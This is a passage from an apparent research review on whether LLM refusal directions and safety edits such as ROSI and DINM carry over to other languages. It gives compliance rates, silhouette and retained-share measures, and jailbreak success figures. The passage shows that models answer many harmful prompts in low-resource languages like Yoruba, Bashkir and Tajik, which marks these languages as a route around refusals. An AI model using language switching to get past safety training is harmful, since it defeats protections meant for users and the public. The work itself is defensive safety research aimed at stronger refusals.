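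To measure the separation, the team used the silhouette score. For a prompt whose average distance is $a$ to its own group and $b$ to the other group, the score is

$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

so a high average means two compact groups that are far apart. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Language | Harmful prompts answered (%) | Silhouette score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English | 1.9 | 0.50 |
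| German | 3.5 | 0.22 |
| Thai | 10.0 | 0.24 |
| Chinese | 11.9 | 0.23 |
| Yoruba | 82.9 | 0.32 |

English has the clearest separation and the fewest failures, but separation doesn't explain the failures in the other languages. Yoruba has a better separation score than German, even though the model answered 83% of harmful prompts in Yoruba. The team attributes this to the Yoruba prompts forming a compact group, which raises the score even when the groups are close together. Measuring distance along the refusal direction alone would test the explanation better.

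The team's choice of prompts may also make the directions look more alike than they are. Before calculating each direction, the team removed harmful prompts that the model was not inclined to refuse. The parallel directions therefore reflect harmful prompts that already triggered some refusal, and the ones that the model fails to refuse in Yoruba may be represented quite differently inside the model.

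For a safety edit to work in a new language, a harmful prompt in that language must have a key that retrieves the value the edit stores, and that value must lead to a refusal. The shared direction meets only the second requirement. Adding a direction to every prompt skips the retrieval step, so it tests only whether the model can turn the direction into a refusal.

ROSI, a safety edit by Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, largely avoids the need for a matching key. It calculates a refusal direction $\hat{s}$ from 50 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions, then writes it into every matrix that adds to the vectors passing between layers:

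$$W' = W + \alpha\,\hat{s}\,\bar{w}^{T}$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength and $\bar{w}$ is the average of the matrix's rows. For an input $k$, the edit adds $\alpha(\bar{w}^{T}k)\hat{s}$ to the matrix's output. Since $\bar{w}$ comes from the original weights and not from harmful prompts, the added term doesn't depend on how closely $k$ resembles an edited key. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ROSI cut the success rate of one set of jailbreaks from 91% to 37%, and the model still answered 99% of ordinary requests.

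### Languages with less training text

Safety training in well-resourced languages is often less effective in low-resource ones, according to the review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026). Newer measurements suggest that the refusal direction shared across languages is also less reliable in low-resource languages.

*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) repeated the refusal-direction experiments on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. Only the Belarusian direction was close to parallel with the English one. Adding the English direction lowered harmful compliance from 24% to 1% in Belarusian, but compliance was still 41% in Bashkir (down from 88%) and 43% in Tajik (down from 92%).

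The improvement in Bashkir is still large given that the Bashkir and English directions were almost at right angles in the layer Ivanova used. They were more alike in later layers, so comparing them at one layer can miss a similarity in others. The translations are a weak point, because Ivanova checked them through related languages and was least confident in the Bashkir ones.

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, had native speakers correct translations into Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. For each language, they measured how much of the English refusal direction $r_{en}$ was present in the difference $r_\ell$ between harmful and harmless prompts:

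$$\text{retained share} = \frac{r_{en}^{T}r_{\ell}}{r_{en}^{T}r_{en}}$$

At layer 16, the share was below 10% in 11 of the 12 published combinations of model and language, and it was often negative. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%, but in Mistral it was −7% for Swahili. How close a language is to English therefore depends on the model as well as the language. Oppong and colleagues did not measure whether the models complied, so a low share doesn't prove that a model was unsafe.

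Weaker transfer doesn't always make a model less safe in low-resource languages. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 configurations of commercial models in ten languages, with ten responses to each prompt. Twenty-two configurations failed most often in English, including all 16 versions of Grok. Grok gave unsafe responses to 22% of English prompts and 12% of Bengali ones, and failure to understand the prompts explained very little of the gap. In low-resource languages, results also varied more between responses to the same prompt, so a single response per prompt is a less reliable measure there.

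General ability in a language is not a good substitute for measuring internal similarity. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) found a correlation of −0.47 between ten frontier models' knowledge scores and attack success across ten languages, but it shrank to −0.03 after the researchers removed average differences between models and between languages.

### A prediction for English edits

These results suggest that an English edit should carry over to another language to the degree that harmful prompts in that language produce internal vectors similar to those of the English prompts used for the edit. Some support comes from Liang and colleagues, who found that amplifying the neurons linked to safety in English reduced harmful responses in other languages by varying amounts. They attribute the weaker results to languages sharing fewer of those neurons with English.

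One could test the prediction on the six models that Dong and colleagues edited with DINM. Let $\Delta W$ be the change that an edit makes to the matrix, $k$ the key for the English prompt and $k'$ the key for its translation. The edit adds $\Delta W k$ to the output for the English prompt and $\Delta W k'$ for the translation, so the share that carries over is

$$u = \frac{(\Delta W k)^{T}(\Delta W k')}{\lVert \Delta W k\rVert^{2}}$$

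This works for edits made by training and for edits made by solving an equation. For an edit to a single key, it closely matches the key-similarity formula used for DELMAN. If the prediction is right, $u$ should usually be lower in Bengali and Hindi, where the edits did worst, and higher in Chinese on Qwen2-7B. $u$ should also predict which individual prompts the model starts to refuse, after allowing for those it refused before the edit.

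The test also needs harmless prompts in every language, since an equally high $u$ for them would suggest over-refusal. If $u$ is high for a harmful Bengali prompt but the model still answers it, the keys are not the problem. Adding the English refusal direction to the same prompt would then show whether the model can turn that direction into a refusal in Bengali.
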